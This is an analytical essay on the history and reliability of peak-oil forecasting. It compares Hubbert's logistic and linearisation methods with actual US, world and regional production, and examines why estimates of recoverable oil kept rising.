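Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived the subject in 1998 with "The End of Cheap Oil", an article in *Scientific American*. It summarised their work for Petroconsultants, a firm that kept a large database of oil fields. According to Boyle and Bentley, the two men added up each country's past production, its reserves (adjusted where they distrusted the official figure) and an estimate of the oil still to be found. They then assumed that output would grow at a set rate until the country had produced half of this total, and after that would fall by a fixed percentage of the remaining oil each year. The method takes the halfway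 rule from the logistic curve but does not fit a logistic curve to the data.

Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist at Princeton, applied Hubbert linearisation to world production and put the peak at about 2005, adding that nothing plausible could delay it until 2009. The table also includes the IEA's 1998 forecast, a model by Ali Bakhtiari and colleagues at the National Iranian Oil Company, and two later academic forecasts, one by Mohr and Evans and one by Gallagher.

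| Forecast | Subject | Method | Predicted peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 1919 | US oil | neither (expert judgement) | by about 1922 | output grew, with interruptions, until 1970 |
| Hubbert, 1956 | US oil | assumed ceiling | about 1965 or 1970 | peak in 1970, exceeded in 2018 |
| Hubbert, 1962 | US oil | fitted logistic | 1967 | peak in 1970 in the 48 states |
| Hubbert, 1956 | US natural gas | assumed ceiling | about 1970 | peak in 1973, exceeded in 2011 |
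| Hubbert, 1956 | world oil | assumed ceiling | about 2000, at 12.5 Gb a year | 35.2 Gb in 2016 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | world oil | assumed ceilings | 1990 or 2000 | output still rising in 2016 |
| Hubbert, 1977 | world oil | assumed ceiling | 1996 | output still rising in 2016 |
| Carter, 1977 | world oil | neither | 1983–85 | 21.7 Gb in 1977, 34 Gb in 2018 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | world conventional oil | ceilings estimated by country | shortly after 2000 | total output kept rising; conventional oil in dispute |
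| IEA, 1998 | world conventional oil | assumed ceiling | 2014 | total output higher in 2016 |
| Deffeyes, 2001–05 | world oil | fitted logistic | about 2005 | total output kept rising |
| Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2004 | world oil | neither (country-level model) | 2006–07, at 81 million barrels a day | 108 million in October 2025 |
| Mohr and Evans, 2007 | world oil | assumed ceiling | 2013 | output higher in 2016 |
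| Gallagher, 2010 | world oil | fitted logistic | 2009, at 30.4 Gb a year | 35.2 Gb in 2016 |

The forecast dates for the US peak were much more accurate than those for the world peak, but Hubbert's US forecasts erred only by being too early. They ranged from 1962 to 1970, including the 1962–64 forecast he made in 1959.

Hubbert's world forecasts also misjudged how fast output would grow, underestimating it in 1956 and overestimating it in 1969, which brought the later forecast's peak forward. In 1956 he assumed a maximum rate of output that the world passed within ten years. In 1969, with a ceiling of 2,100 Gb on total production, he had output reaching 100 million barrels a day in 2000, when the actual figure was about 75 million.

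Boyle and Bentley defend two of the failed forecasts on the grounds that both assumed unrestrained growth. In 1977 Hubbert forecast a peak in 1996, and in 1979 Harry Warman of BP forecast that output outside the communist countries would peak in about 1985. Demand then fell in the early 1980s, so the world used its oil more slowly than either man expected. Hubbert had added that if production stayed flat, it could continue at that level until 2035.

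This defence explains a delay of some years but not the whole error. Hubbert's 1977 ceiling was 2,000 Gb, so under the halfway rule output should have peaked when cumulative production reached 1,000 Gb, however quickly or slowly demand had grown. The world reached that total in about 2003, and output kept growing. Adding nine years at 35 Gb a year to the 2016 total puts cumulative production at about 1,740 Gb by the end of 2025. If the halfway rule holds and the peak is still ahead, the ceiling must be at least 3,500 Gb. None of the near-term peak forecasts that Boyle and Bentley list assumed more than 3,000 Gb. The comparison is somewhat unfair to forecasts of conventional oil alone, because the cumulative total includes tight oil and oil sands.

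Agreement among forecasters was also a poor guide. Between 1972 and 1981, Esso, a report for a United Nations conference, the UK Department of Energy, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues, and the World Bank all expected a peak, a plateau or growing scarcity around 2000. Those that gave a ceiling put it between 1,900 and 2,500 Gb. Boyle and Bentley think that many forecasters of the period were using Hubbert's results or his general method, in which case their dates were not independent.

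Richard Miller, who built a field-by-field forecasting model at BP, had a different problem. Companies often brought new discoveries into production later than he had assumed, so actual output fell short of his forecasts and the model's peak kept moving back. By 2004 the model put the peak at 2025, assuming the OPEC countries produced all they could. It is too soon to judge that forecast, particularly because a war affected output in 2026.

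A larger collection of forecasts shows the same tendency to call the peak too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, plotted the predicted peak year against the year of prediction for the forecasts listed on Wikipedia. They concluded that such forecasts had "fairly consistently failed so far", even though oil forecasters have plenty of data and good reason to believe the supply is finite.

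The plot is better evidence of repeated false alarms than of a fault in logistic fitting. Sandberg and colleagues point out that not all the forecasts came from fitted S-curves; in the table above, only three of the fourteen did. Their median line also leaves out each forecast once its date has passed without a peak. This keeps the line ahead of the present, so part of its steady shift to later dates comes from how they calculated it. A list of predicted peaks also omits forecasters who expected no peak at all.

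Adam Brandt surveyed 45 mathematical models of oil depletion in 2010. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* quotes his conclusion that they "have fared poorly in predicting global oil production". Brandt saw no scientific justification for using any of them to predict the year of a peak.

### Did tight oil falsify the theory?

Deming argues that the rise in US output after 2008 "effectively falsified" peak oil theory. By his calculation, the country produced more than 13 times as much oil in 2019 as Hubbert's 150 Gb curve projected, and more than 6 times as much as the 200 Gb curve projected. He adds that Ohio, which Hubbert had used in 1956 as an example of long decline, produced over 27 million barrels in 2019, exceeding its 1890s peak.

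This verdict is fair to the curves of 1956, but it is less clear that it applies to the theory. Hubbert allowed for several maxima as early as 1941, and Deming takes this as an admission that a single curve could predict very little. But a theory that allows several maxima also allows a second, higher one. The new record instead refuted the assumption that US output would follow a single curve, which Hubbert needed in order to name a date.

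Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil. Boyle and Bentley cite his statement at the 1980 symposium that his studies excluded "oil shale, coal, and the Orinoco heavy oil". That list does not quite cover tight oil. Producers must heat oil shale to make oil, whereas tight oil is already liquid and they only have to open a path for it out of the rock.

A better defence is that the 1956 forecast covered only oil that companies could produce by the methods then in use, which excludes oil from long horizontal wells in fractured rock. Hubbert set this limit half a century before anyone needed it to defend the forecast. By 1962, however, he was allowing for future improvements in exploration and production, so the defence is weaker for his ceilings of 170 Gb in 1962 and 163 Gb in 1982.

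### Comparing the same kinds of oil

One can test the defence by taking the US total of 239 Gb at the end of 2021 and subtracting the oil that Hubbert left out. Tight oil accounts for a little over 20 Gb and Alaska for roughly another 20 Gb, which leaves a little under 200 Gb. That remainder still includes oil from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico, much of it from beyond the continental shelf.

On this narrower count, the forecast date holds up well, because conventional output in the 48 states peaked in 1970 and has not returned to that level. The higher ceiling of 1956 also looks much better than it does against the full total. The ceilings of 150, 163 and 170 Gb were still too low. Cumulative production on this count is well above all three and about equal to the 196 Gb that Hubbert accepted in 1982 as a possible upper figure, and the fields are still producing.

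US oil output fell more slowly than Hubbert forecast, even excluding tight oil. Deming's ratios imply that Hubbert's higher curve, the 200 Gb one, gave less than 0.75 Gb for 2019. Theodore Modis, in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, puts US output from traditional extraction at 1.7 Gb in 2018. Even without Alaska's small share, that is about twice the curve's figure.

The close fit Modis found for this traditional oil is the strongest recent support for the logistic curve. Output visibly departed from the curve only once in about a hundred years of data, in a hump between 2012 and 2017, and then returned to the declining curve.

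This fit is less impressive than it looks because Modis removed the oil from fracturing after it had spoiled the fit. He argued that it was a "mutation" and deserved its own curve. Under that rule, the old curve would have looked just as good even if fracturing had added ten times as much oil.

Modis's forecasts are a harder test because his data end in the first half of 2018. His logistic curve for fractured oil was only 30% complete, and he used it to forecast a peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half. Adding the two curves, he expected US output to fall to 2.9 Gb in 2025 and 1.3 Gb in 2030. Actual output in 2025 was 5.0 Gb, 72% more than forecast. The Permian basin alone produced about 2.4 Gb that year, most of it from fractured wells, while Modis had expected 2.0 Gb from fracturing in the whole country.

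This was another premature saturation call, based on a curve that Modis described as an excellent fit. His forecast for traditional oil, 0.86 Gb in 2025, was probably too low as well. Judging by the EIA's figures, federal waters in the Gulf were producing roughly 2 million barrels a day, or about 0.7 Gb a year, which would leave less than 0.2 Gb of the forecast for Alaska and every older field on land. Modis wrote that only an event on the scale of a major war or the mastery of nuclear fusion would upset his forecasts, but by the end of 2025 neither had happened in any form that could explain the gap.

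The same defence can be made for some of the world forecasts. Fatih Birol, then the IEA's chief economist, said in 2011 that world crude output had peaked in 2006. If that is right for conventional crude, Deffeyes was close, and Campbell and Laherrère were a few years early. The defence doesn't apply to other forecasts in the same tradition that covered all liquid fuels. A 2003 model by Campbell and Anders Sivertsson projected that total supply would be 25 million barrels a day short of demand by 2020. Pierre-René Bauquis, formerly of the oil company Total, expected all liquids to peak in 2020 at 95 million barrels a day. By October 2025 supply was 13 million barrels a day above that level.

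Counting only conventional oil therefore makes the 1970 date correct and the 2005 date defensible, but it also makes the forecasts less useful. Some economists, whom Boyle and Bentley criticise, argue that buyers cannot tell one kind of oil from another, so a limit on conventional oil alone matters little economically. Carter warned Americans in 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out", and a peak in one category would not have justified that warning. However, total American output fell by half and took 38 years to start rising again, and an official who ignored Hubbert in 1970 would have failed to anticipate that decline.

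### Regions that peaked

Regional peaks are common, and they are the best evidence that depletion affects oil production. Boyle and Bentley found that more than 60 of about 100 producing countries had passed their peak in conventional oil by 2006. They explain that companies tend to bring the largest fields into production first. Once discovery slows, the later and smaller fields add too little to offset the decline of the early ones.

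In the North Sea, British oil output peaked in 1999, after an earlier high in the mid-1980s, and Norwegian output peaked in 2001. Neither country has come near its record since. The UK Department of Energy wrote in 1976 that the world peak would come in about 2000, not long after Britain's, but world output did not peak then.

A world peak is harder to forecast than a regional one. When one region declines, companies can move their money and rigs to another, and world output can grow as long as the new regions add more than the old ones lose. A single mature region is also easier to forecast because explorers have already found most of its large fields. But even a regional peak can turn out to be temporary when companies learn to produce a different kind of oil. Boyle and Bentley's count covered only conventional oil, and the United States would no longer belong in it if it covered total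 output.

### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters who expected plenty of oil also made errors. Boyle and Bentley list six forecasts, published between 1998 and 2004, that gave a figure for oil output in 2020.

| Forecast | Output in 2020 (million barrels a day) | Output in 2030 (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| World Energy Council, 1998 | 90 | 100 |
| IEA, 2000 | 103 | – |
| US Department of Energy, 2002 | 109 | – |
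| Shell scenario, 2002 | 100 | 105 |
| European Union study, 2003 | 102 | 120 |
| ExxonMobil, 2004 | 114 | 118 |

The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for comparison, but four of the six forecasts for that year were also above world demand in 2024. Demand in 2024 was 100 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). ExxonMobil's forecast of 114 million was higher even than supply in October 2025, which was 108 million on a measure that probably includes more kinds of fuel.

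Official forecasters were also wrong about individual countries and about dates. In its main scenario in 2005, the IEA projected that Saudi Arabia would produce 18 million barrels a day by 2030, but Saudi output has stayed far below that. In 2001 the EIA calculated that, with a ceiling of about 3,000 Gb, world output would peak in 2016 if it then fell by 2% a year, or in 2037 if it fell by 10%. Boyle and Bentley considered the 10% rate unrealistic, and the 2016 peak date calculated from the 2% rate has now passed.

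The highest ceiling estimated for total US production was the Geological Survey's 590 Gb. The country had produced two-fifths of that by the end of 2021, and producing the rest at the 2025 rate would take another 70 years. Nobody can yet say whether 590 Gb was too high, but it was a worse guide to the following decades than Hubbert's figures because it gave no indication of the decline after 1970.

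The optimists' errors hurt their reputation less than failed peak forecasts hurt that of Hubbert's followers. One reason is that people remember a predicted shortage that never arrives more than an overestimate of demand in 2020. Another is that some of the best-known optimists, such as Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch, ruled out a near-term peak on economic grounds and saw no need to estimate the resource. They were right about the early 2000s, but their argument is hard to check against later production because it gave no date or quantity.

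### A peak in demand

Most current forecasts of a peak concern demand. Gas Outlook reports that in the Stated Policies Scenario of the IEA's 2025 outlook, oil use reaches 102 million barrels a day in 2030 and then declines gradually. This scenario includes policies that governments have developed in detail but not yet put into force. In the Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies already in force, demand does not peak before mid-century, rising to 105 million barrels a day in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. OPEC expects 123 million in 2050.

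The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) attributes the difference between the two scenarios to their assumptions about policies and technologies. The size of the recoverable resource, which determined the peak date in Hubbert's forecasts, does not contribute to this difference. Each scenario shows what would follow from a set of policies, and the IEA does not assign it a probability.

Some analysts saw the scenario with rising demand as a retreat, because demand had peaked before 2030 in all three of the previous year's scenarios. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, calls this comparison inaccurate. The IEA had not published a Current Policies Scenario since 2019 and brought it back under pressure from Washington. It is more accurate to compare each scenario with its own earlier version, and on that basis the expected peak moved only slightly, from just before 2030 to about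 2030.

The 2026 outlook shows that such a peak has little to do with geology. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, that the main scenarios changed little despite the war in the Gulf. The IEA added a case in which oil and gas decline more steeply because governments respond to the crisis by relying less on imported fuel. In this case, an interruption of supply lowers demand years later, although the oil is still in the ground. The output of late 2025 may remain the record for this reason.

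A production record alone may not show whether output peaked because of depletion or falling demand. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe on Pennsylvania's anthracite coal production, which closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve. The state still has anthracite, and output fell because customers wanted less of it. A logistic curve fitted to that record would estimate how much coal people chose to burn, not how much the state could have supplied. If world oil output peaks around 2030, prices and idle capacity will be better evidence of the cause than the shape of the curve. Depletion should raise prices while producers run their wells at full capacity, whereas falling demand should leave prices weak and wells idle.

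## What refitting the curve across regions, dates and formulas shows

Researchers can use existing production records to test the curve behind a peak forecast well before the forecast itself can be scored. They have fitted the curve to many regions, replaced the logistic with other formulas, and cut records short to see whether adding later years changes the estimated ceiling. If fitting measures how much oil a region will yield, the estimate for that region should change little with the formula or the cutoff year.

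### Hubbert linearisation step by step

Hubbert linearisation, the shortcut behind Deffeyes's world forecast, has four steps:

1. Divide each year's production, P, by cumulative production at the end of that year, Q.
2. Plot the ratio P/Q against Q.
3. Choose a starting year after which the points lie roughly on a line, and fit a line to them.
4. Extend the line until it meets the horizontal axis. Production there is zero, so the value of Q is the ceiling, U.

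The point where the line meets the vertical axis gives the growth constant k.

This example from the Permian basin uses figures from *HUBBERT'S UNRELIABILITY-2* by the oil analyst Richard Nehring (2006). The 1964 production rate is approximate.

| Year | Q (Gb) | P (Gb per year) | P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10.5 | 0.52 | 0.0495 |
| 1974 | 17.9 | 0.746 | 0.0417 |
| 1982 | 22.4 | 0.561 | 0.0251 |
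| 2000 | 30.2 | 0.333 | 0.0110 |

Suppose a forecaster in 1982 draws the line from 1974. Over those eight years Q rose by 4.5 Gb and the ratio fell by 0.0166, or about 0.0037 for each Gb produced. At that rate, the ratio would fall from 0.0251 to zero after another 6.8 Gb, which puts the ceiling at 29.2 Gb. If the line starts in 1964 instead, the ratio falls by only 0.0021 per Gb and the ceiling is about 35 Gb. Starting the line a decade earlier nearly doubles the estimate of the oil still to come. By 2000 the basin had produced 30.2 Gb, more than the lower ceiling. A line drawn from 1982 to 2000 puts the ceiling at 36.4 Gb.

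In practice, people fit the line to every year after a chosen starting point, which reduces the effect of short-term swings but leaves the starting point to their judgement. They have to drop the early years because Q is then so small that ordinary changes in output shift the ratio sharply. In the US plot by Sorrell and Speirs, the points scatter widely until cumulative production passes 50 Gb in the mid-1950s. After that, they follow a nearly straight line that gives a ceiling of 260 to 270 Gb. A logistic curve fitted directly to US production of crude oil and natural gas liquids (light liquids produced with gas) gave 257 Gb.

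The United States had produced 227 Gb of crude oil and natural gas liquids by the end of 2007, including 197 Gb of crude. By Deming's count, its crude production had reached 239 Gb by the end of 2021. Those additional 42 Gb, about half of them tight oil, raise the combined total to about 269 Gb, even without counting gas liquids produced after 2007. The country therefore reached the estimated ceiling within 14 years, even though the estimate had drawn on nearly four decades of data from after the 1970 peak.

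Linearisation also has a statistical flaw. Q appears on both axes, so an error in Q moves a point in both directions at once, and the usual formulas for the uncertainty of a fitted line do not apply. A further problem arises if output falls more slowly than it rose. One curve with that property is the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that inflects at about 37% of its ceiling. For a Gompertz curve, with b as its rate constant,

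P/Q = b ln(U/Q)

and the plot bends instead of running straight. A line that follows the bend closely when a quarter of the oil is gone meets the axis at 60% of the true ceiling. At the halfway point it meets the axis at 85%. Sorrell and Speirs saw this kind of bend in several of the regions they studied, and in such regions linearisation will keep giving ceilings that are too low.

### Good fits with very different ceilings

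Curves with very different ceilings can fit the same oil record almost equally well, so the close fit that forecasters often cite is weak evidence for any particular ceiling. The common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. When Alfred Cavallo refitted Hubbert's US data from 1962 in the Oil & Gas Journal, R² fell only from 0.9991 to 0.9946 as the ceiling rose from 150 to 600 billion barrels.

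The decline in US production after 1970 did not settle where the curve's ceiling lay. In 1991 Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann fitted a logistic to US production up to 1988, including 18 years of data from after the peak. As they raised the ceiling from 160 to 250 Gb, adjusted R² (a measure of fit that penalises extra variables) changed only from 0.9880 to 0.9909. That 90 Gb difference is far more than the country had produced before Hubbert's first forecast.

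Changing the formula makes at least as much difference. In 1962 C. L. Moore fitted a Gompertz curve to the same US production data as Hubbert. It fitted about as well as Hubbert's curve but gave a ceiling almost twice as high. In 1981 John Wiorkowski compared two more flexible curves, a generalised Richards curve, which can take a logistic or a Gompertz shape, and a Weibull curve from probability theory. Both curves fitted US cumulative production equally well, but the Richards curve gave a ceiling of 445 Gb and the Weibull curve 235 Gb. Total US crude production has since passed the Weibull ceiling, which the 1981 fits could not have ruled out.

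J. M. Ryan, who had objected to Hubbert's logistic in 1965, concluded in 1966 that a good fit does not provide "a sound basis for long-term extrapolation". The logistic and Gompertz curves each have three adjustable constants, so either will fit almost any total that rises steadily.

World production data give an even clearer case of a close fit with an impossible ceiling. Sorrell and Speirs fitted a logistic curve to world cumulative production up to 2007. R² was 0.999, and the ceiling was about 1,450 Gb, with a standard error of only 17 Gb. They then fitted the matching bell curve to yearly production from the same data, and the ceiling rose to about 1,860 Gb. The two ceilings should agree, because the bell curve is the slope of the logistic. Companies had already discovered about 2,370 Gb by then, so both ceilings were too low when they were calculated. Cumulative production passed the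 lower ceiling in about 2017.

The standard error was so small because errors in such fits persist from one year to the next. The logistic has no term for an oil embargo, so it stayed above actual output for years after 1973. Standard regression formulas assume that each year's error is independent of the last. When errors persist, the formulas overstate both the quality of the fit and the precision of the estimated ceiling.

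Sorrell and Speirs removed most of this correlation by adding the previous year's output to the model. The new version tracked past production much better than the plain bell curve, but the ceiling no longer appeared in the equation, and they could not recover it. Other researchers have added oil prices and regulation to the curve, which also improves the fit to past data but may not change the estimated ceiling much.

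### The shape of real production records

In 2007, Adam Brandt tested the bell shape by fitting six models to production records from 139 regions. Three were symmetric: a Hubbert curve, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. The other three had an extra parameter that let the decline differ from the rise.

Hubbert's curve is symmetric, but Sorrell and Speirs report that more than 90% of the 74 regions past their peak had grown faster than they were declining. Brandt fitted an exponential model to 67 of these regions and found that the median region grew by 7.8% a year and declined by 2.6%. The average rate of decline was 4.1% a year when he counted every region equally, but 1.9% when he weighted them by production, because large regions declined more slowly.

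If a region's output grew steadily at 7.8% a year and then declined at 2.6%, the region would produce three times as much oil after its peak as before it, so the peak would come with only a quarter of the oil gone. A forecaster who used the halfway rule, which assumes a symmetric curve, would double the amount produced by the peak and get half the true ceiling. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates are medians from many different regions, but the rule would clearly put the ceiling too low. This is consistent with the US record, in which conventional output fell more slowly than Hubbert had drawn it.

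Brandt's results support the more basic claim that regions peak and then decline over a long period. These results depend, though, on which regions looked past their peak in 2007. The United States looked past its peak then, but it set a new production record eleven years later.

The US record also made the logistic curve look better than it generally is. Sorrell and Speirs note that the curve fits US production well, through two world wars, several recessions and two oil shocks, but fits production in most other regions less well. This may be because output elsewhere comes from fewer fields, so the fields' individual histories don't average out.

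### The same basins at three dates

A fair test of a forecasting method uses only the data available at the time of the forecast. Nehring tested Hubbert's method this way on two of the five largest oil provinces in the United States, the Permian basin and California's San Joaquin Valley. *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) describes how he applied the method as of 1964, 1982 and 2000, projected production to 2020 each time, and compared the projections with actual output through 2004.

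Like Hubbert in his later work, Nehring plotted cumulative discoveries, rather than fitting a logistic to production, and took the level where the curve flattened as the ceiling. He then projected production so that it would use up that total. Each estimate has a second version that applies Hubbert's correction for the growth of recently discovered fields.

| Data up to | Permian ceiling (Gb) | Permian, corrected | San Joaquin ceiling (Gb) | San Joaquin, corrected |
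|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 19 | 27.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 1982 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 2000 | 35.75 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 16.15 |

In both basins, the uncorrected ceiling roughly doubled in 36 years. The basins looked nearly finished at every estimate because drillers had already found more than 80% of the estimated ceiling, and usually more than 90%.

The production forecasts missed by even more. Using 1964 data, the method forecast that the San Joaquin Valley would produce 16 million barrels in 2000, or 41 million with the correction. Actual output was 218 million. For the Permian, it forecast 59 million barrels, or 175 million with the correction, and actual output was 333 million. Nehring made six forecasts from dates before a basin's peak. He reports in *HUBBERT’S: UNRELIABILITY-3* (2006) that all six missed the peak and that five implied it had already passed. The sixth put the Permian's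 peak at 583 million barrels in 1970, but output reached 746 million in 1974.

The method predicted discoveries in new fields well. The uncorrected Permian curve of 1964 implied that new fields would add another 1.4 Gb, and drillers found 1.6 Gb by 2000. In the San Joaquin Valley, the corresponding figures were 0.26 Gb and 0.29 Gb. The ceilings were too low because estimates for old fields kept growing, which no one could have predicted from a curve of new discoveries. Fields discovered by 1950 account for 83% of the later increase in the Permian and 98% of it in the San Joaquin Valley.

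Hubbert's defenders can answer, as they do about tight oil, that much of the growth came from unconventional oil, in this case oil recovered by steam heating and other special techniques. Nehring concedes that Hubbert's method would have been fairly accurate for both basins if such oil were excluded. But he thinks excluding it makes the method irrelevant, since unconventional sources had come to dominate new reserves and production in the Western Hemisphere.

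Nehring studied only two basins, and he chose mature ones with huge old fields that had a great deal of room for growth. But other evidence also supports the result. In 1977 DeVerle Harris tested Hubbert's method of plotting oil found per foot of drilling, which had given a US ceiling of about 170 Gb. Hubbert had forced his curve through the latest data point and made the area under it match past discoveries. When Harris used an ordinary statistical fit instead, the ceiling was 134 Gb, less than drillers had already found. Harris also repeated Hubbert's procedure on shortened records, and the ceiling tended to rise with each block of drilling he added.

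Nehring underestimated the Permian too. He called 1974 the basin's "ultimate peak" and thought 45 to 50 Gb of recoverable oil was possible by 2050. In 2025 the basin produced about 2.4 Gb, more than three times its 1974 output.

### Consistency across ten regions

Sorrell and Speirs checked more regions and techniques. They took ten regions, mostly single countries, from a commercial database that included some of the data behind Campbell's and Laherrère's forecasts, and they had to keep the regions' names confidential. They compared three ways of estimating a ceiling: linearisation of production, an S-curve fitted to cumulative discoveries over time, and a "creaming curve", which plots cumulative discoveries against the number of exploratory wells. They counted two estimates as consistent if the difference was less than 20% of the oil the region had already produced or discovered.

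| Comparison | Regions with consistent ceilings |
|---|---|
| Linearisation, as later years come in | 4 of 10 |
| Logistic fitted to discoveries, as later years come in | 6 of 10 |
| Gompertz fitted to discoveries, as later years come in | 3 of 10 |
| Logistic and Gompertz fitted to the same discoveries | 5 of 10 |
| All three techniques on the same region | 1 of the 6 that allowed a creaming curve |

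In several regions the linearisation plot broke into separate straight stretches, each implying a different ceiling. In the worst case, a region still well short of its peak, the first stretch implied a ceiling equal to 14% of what the region had produced by 2007, the next 67%, and the latest 559%. Each stretch looked like a settled trend at the time. Plotting onshore and offshore production separately, the usual remedy, left breaks in both plots. Most of these breaks raised the estimated ceiling, so Sorrell and Speirs concluded that linearisation tends to underestimate the resource.

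The discovery curves showed no such bias over time, but their ceilings depended heavily on the formula. The Gompertz ceiling was higher than the logistic one in all ten regions. On average, the gap was 59% of the oil already discovered, while R² differed by 0.001. In one region, both curves had an R² of 0.999, but the Gompertz ceiling was a third higher.

The tests over time probably made the discovery curves look better than they would have in practice. The database backdates later upward revisions to the year a field was discovered, so a record cut off at 1985 still reflected what engineers knew about those fields in 2007. A forecaster working in 1985 would have had smaller and less accurate figures. On the other hand, Sorrell and Speirs treated most countries as single units, a cruder approach than a careful analyst would take, and they did not claim that ten regions represent the world.

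### Adding more cycles

A break in the line often marks a new wave of exploration or a new technique, and the obvious repair is a multi-cycle model. Cumulative production becomes a sum of S-curves, each with its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, and the region's ceiling is the sum of theirs:

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Models that add several curves together often describe the past well, and sometimes the separate curves correspond to real events. Illinois, for example, had two waves of discovery. In a 2005 study of British offshore fields, Alexander Kemp and Sola Kasim found that a sum of logistic curves fitted better than a single one.

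Each additional cycle adds three parameters to the model. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten data points per parameter. When Sorrell and Speirs fitted two creaming curves to one region, following Campbell and Laherrère's method, the second curve had seven data points for two parameters. In the three regions where they tried both versions, replacing one curve with two raised R² by an average of 0.017 and lowered the estimated ceiling by about as much oil as had ever been discovered in the region.

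Analysts also tend to choose the number of cycles from the data and find the historical reason later. Laherrère described Middle Eastern discoveries with two curves in 2003 and with four in 2004. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) fitted French production from 1958 to 2016, which has more than one peak, and estimated that something changed in about 1970. The paper links this change to the exploration that France began in the 1970s in response to the oil crisis. That may be right, but the embargo came in 1973, and estimating the date of a change from production data doesn't confirm what caused it.

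The US record shows how little a multi-cycle fit can establish about future output. In *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*, Canuto and Mazza (2021) fitted US crude production with two logistic curves, whose ceilings convert to about 230 and 46 Gb, or 276 Gb together. The fit left an unexplained bump around 2015, which they thought probably hid another cycle between the two, though they wrote that only future production data could confirm or contradict this. US cumulative production had probably passed 255 Gb by the end of 2025. At that year's rate it would reach 276 Gb in about four years, so unless output is about to collapse, the model needs another cycle.

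Sorrell and Speirs cite a study of the Paris basin in which a creaming curve based on data up to 1986 gave an estimate of 15 million tonnes of recoverable oil. With data up to 1996, after exploration had started in a second area, the same method gave 46 million tonnes. Fitting a separate curve to each area in 1986 would not have helped, because there were no data yet from the second area.

### Where refits are more reliable

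Estimates of the ceiling agree best in regions that explorers have covered thoroughly and where output is well past its peak. The logistic and Gompertz curves gave ceilings within 10% of each other in five of the ten regions that Sorrell and Speirs tested, and in most of those five, total discoveries had visibly levelled off. At that stage the choice of formula makes little difference to the ceiling, which is also why *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* could put such a narrow margin on the ceiling for traditional US oil. However, some regions long past their peak still gave inconsistent results.

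Smaller and more uniform units help as well. Engineers have long used a similar plot for single fields. If a field's output declines by a constant percentage each year, its production rate is proportional to the oil it has yet to yield,

P = b(U − Q)

where b is the rate of decline. A plot of P against Q is then a straight line that meets the axis at the field's ceiling. For the Forties field in the North Sea, this gives about 420 million cubic metres, or 2.6 Gb. The operators introduced enhanced recovery there in 1986. Output rose for a time and then fell back, and the ceiling hardly changed. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) builds on the same idea and forecasts each field separately instead of fitting one curve to a country's total. Such forecasts require field data that many countries do not publish, and they still need a separate estimate for fields that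 nobody has found.

Hubbert said linearisation was likely to be reliable only after a region had produced more than a third of its oil, but nobody can check that without already knowing how much the region will produce in total. Supporters sometimes test the method by seeing whether a region peaked near the halfway mark. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* puts the North Sea's peak at 52% of its total. If that total comes from a fitted logistic, a figure close to half partly results from the choice of curve, because a logistic always puts peak production at the halfway mark.

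A retrospective fit can show that a region's output followed a bell curve and can fairly estimate what the existing fields will still yield if techniques and prices change little, but it cannot show whether they will change. By 2000, the Permian's output had been declining for a quarter of a century, its discoveries had dwindled to almost nothing, and every curve fitted to it projected further decline. Whether such a basin has another cycle ahead of it depends on factors the curves leave out, such as how much oil remains in the rock and what it would cost to extract. By Nehring's figures, the Permian originally held at least 95 Gb, and producers had extracted less than a third of it.

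## Why estimates of recoverable oil kept rising

A field's recoverable oil equals the oil originally in its rock multiplied by the recovery factor, which is the share producers can get out. A regional estimate rises when companies find new fields, learn that an old field holds more than they thought, or raise its recovery factor. It also rises when its compilers start counting a kind of oil they used to leave out. Some techniques increase the total a region will yield, while others only bring the same oil to the surface sooner. Production climbs at first in both cases, so the production curve alone does not show which is happening.

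### Illinois: deeper fields and water flooding

Commercial oil production in Illinois began in 1905. Until 1937 most of the oil came from rock less than 1,000 feet deep, according to the Illinois Department of Natural Resources. The early fields lay along a fold at the margin of the state's oil basin, and *A History of Illinois Basin Oil Exploration* puts their peak at 33 million barrels in 1910. Time's 1937 article *Midwest Oil* gives the state's 1936 output as 4 million barrels. Output had fallen by about 8% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, the state would have produced only about another 50 million barrels.

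Geologists already knew that the whole basin might hold oil, but explorers had ignored its deeper part. The seismograph let them search there without relying on outcrops. Crews set off explosive charges, timed the echoes from buried layers and mapped structures where oil might have collected. Between 1937 and 1941, the major companies used these new techniques to find most of the basin's large fields.

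Oilmen expected the new fields to yield 3 to 4 million barrels in their first year. That was about right for 1937, when the state's output rose to 7.4 million barrels, but output reached 24 million in 1938, according to the Illinois Petroleum Resources Board, an industry body. *Recent Developments in Oil and Gas in Illinois* (Cohee, 1941) gives 94.3 million for 1939. *Oil and Gas Development in Illinois in 1940* reports that the state produced 146.8 million barrels in 1940, a quarter of it from one limestone formation in two fields. The 1940 output was more than four times the 1910 peak, and about three times what the state would have produced in all the years after 1936 if the old decline had continued.

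Illinois producers later also recovered more oil from existing fields by water flooding, which means pumping water into some wells to push the remaining oil towards others. The state geologists whose figures Hubbert used in 1956 counted 1.8 Gb already produced and expected another 0.5 Gb from existing fields by ordinary methods. They expected a further 1.0 Gb from water flooding, which raised the expected total yield of those fields by more than 40%. This oil added to the URR because ordinary methods would have left it in the rock.

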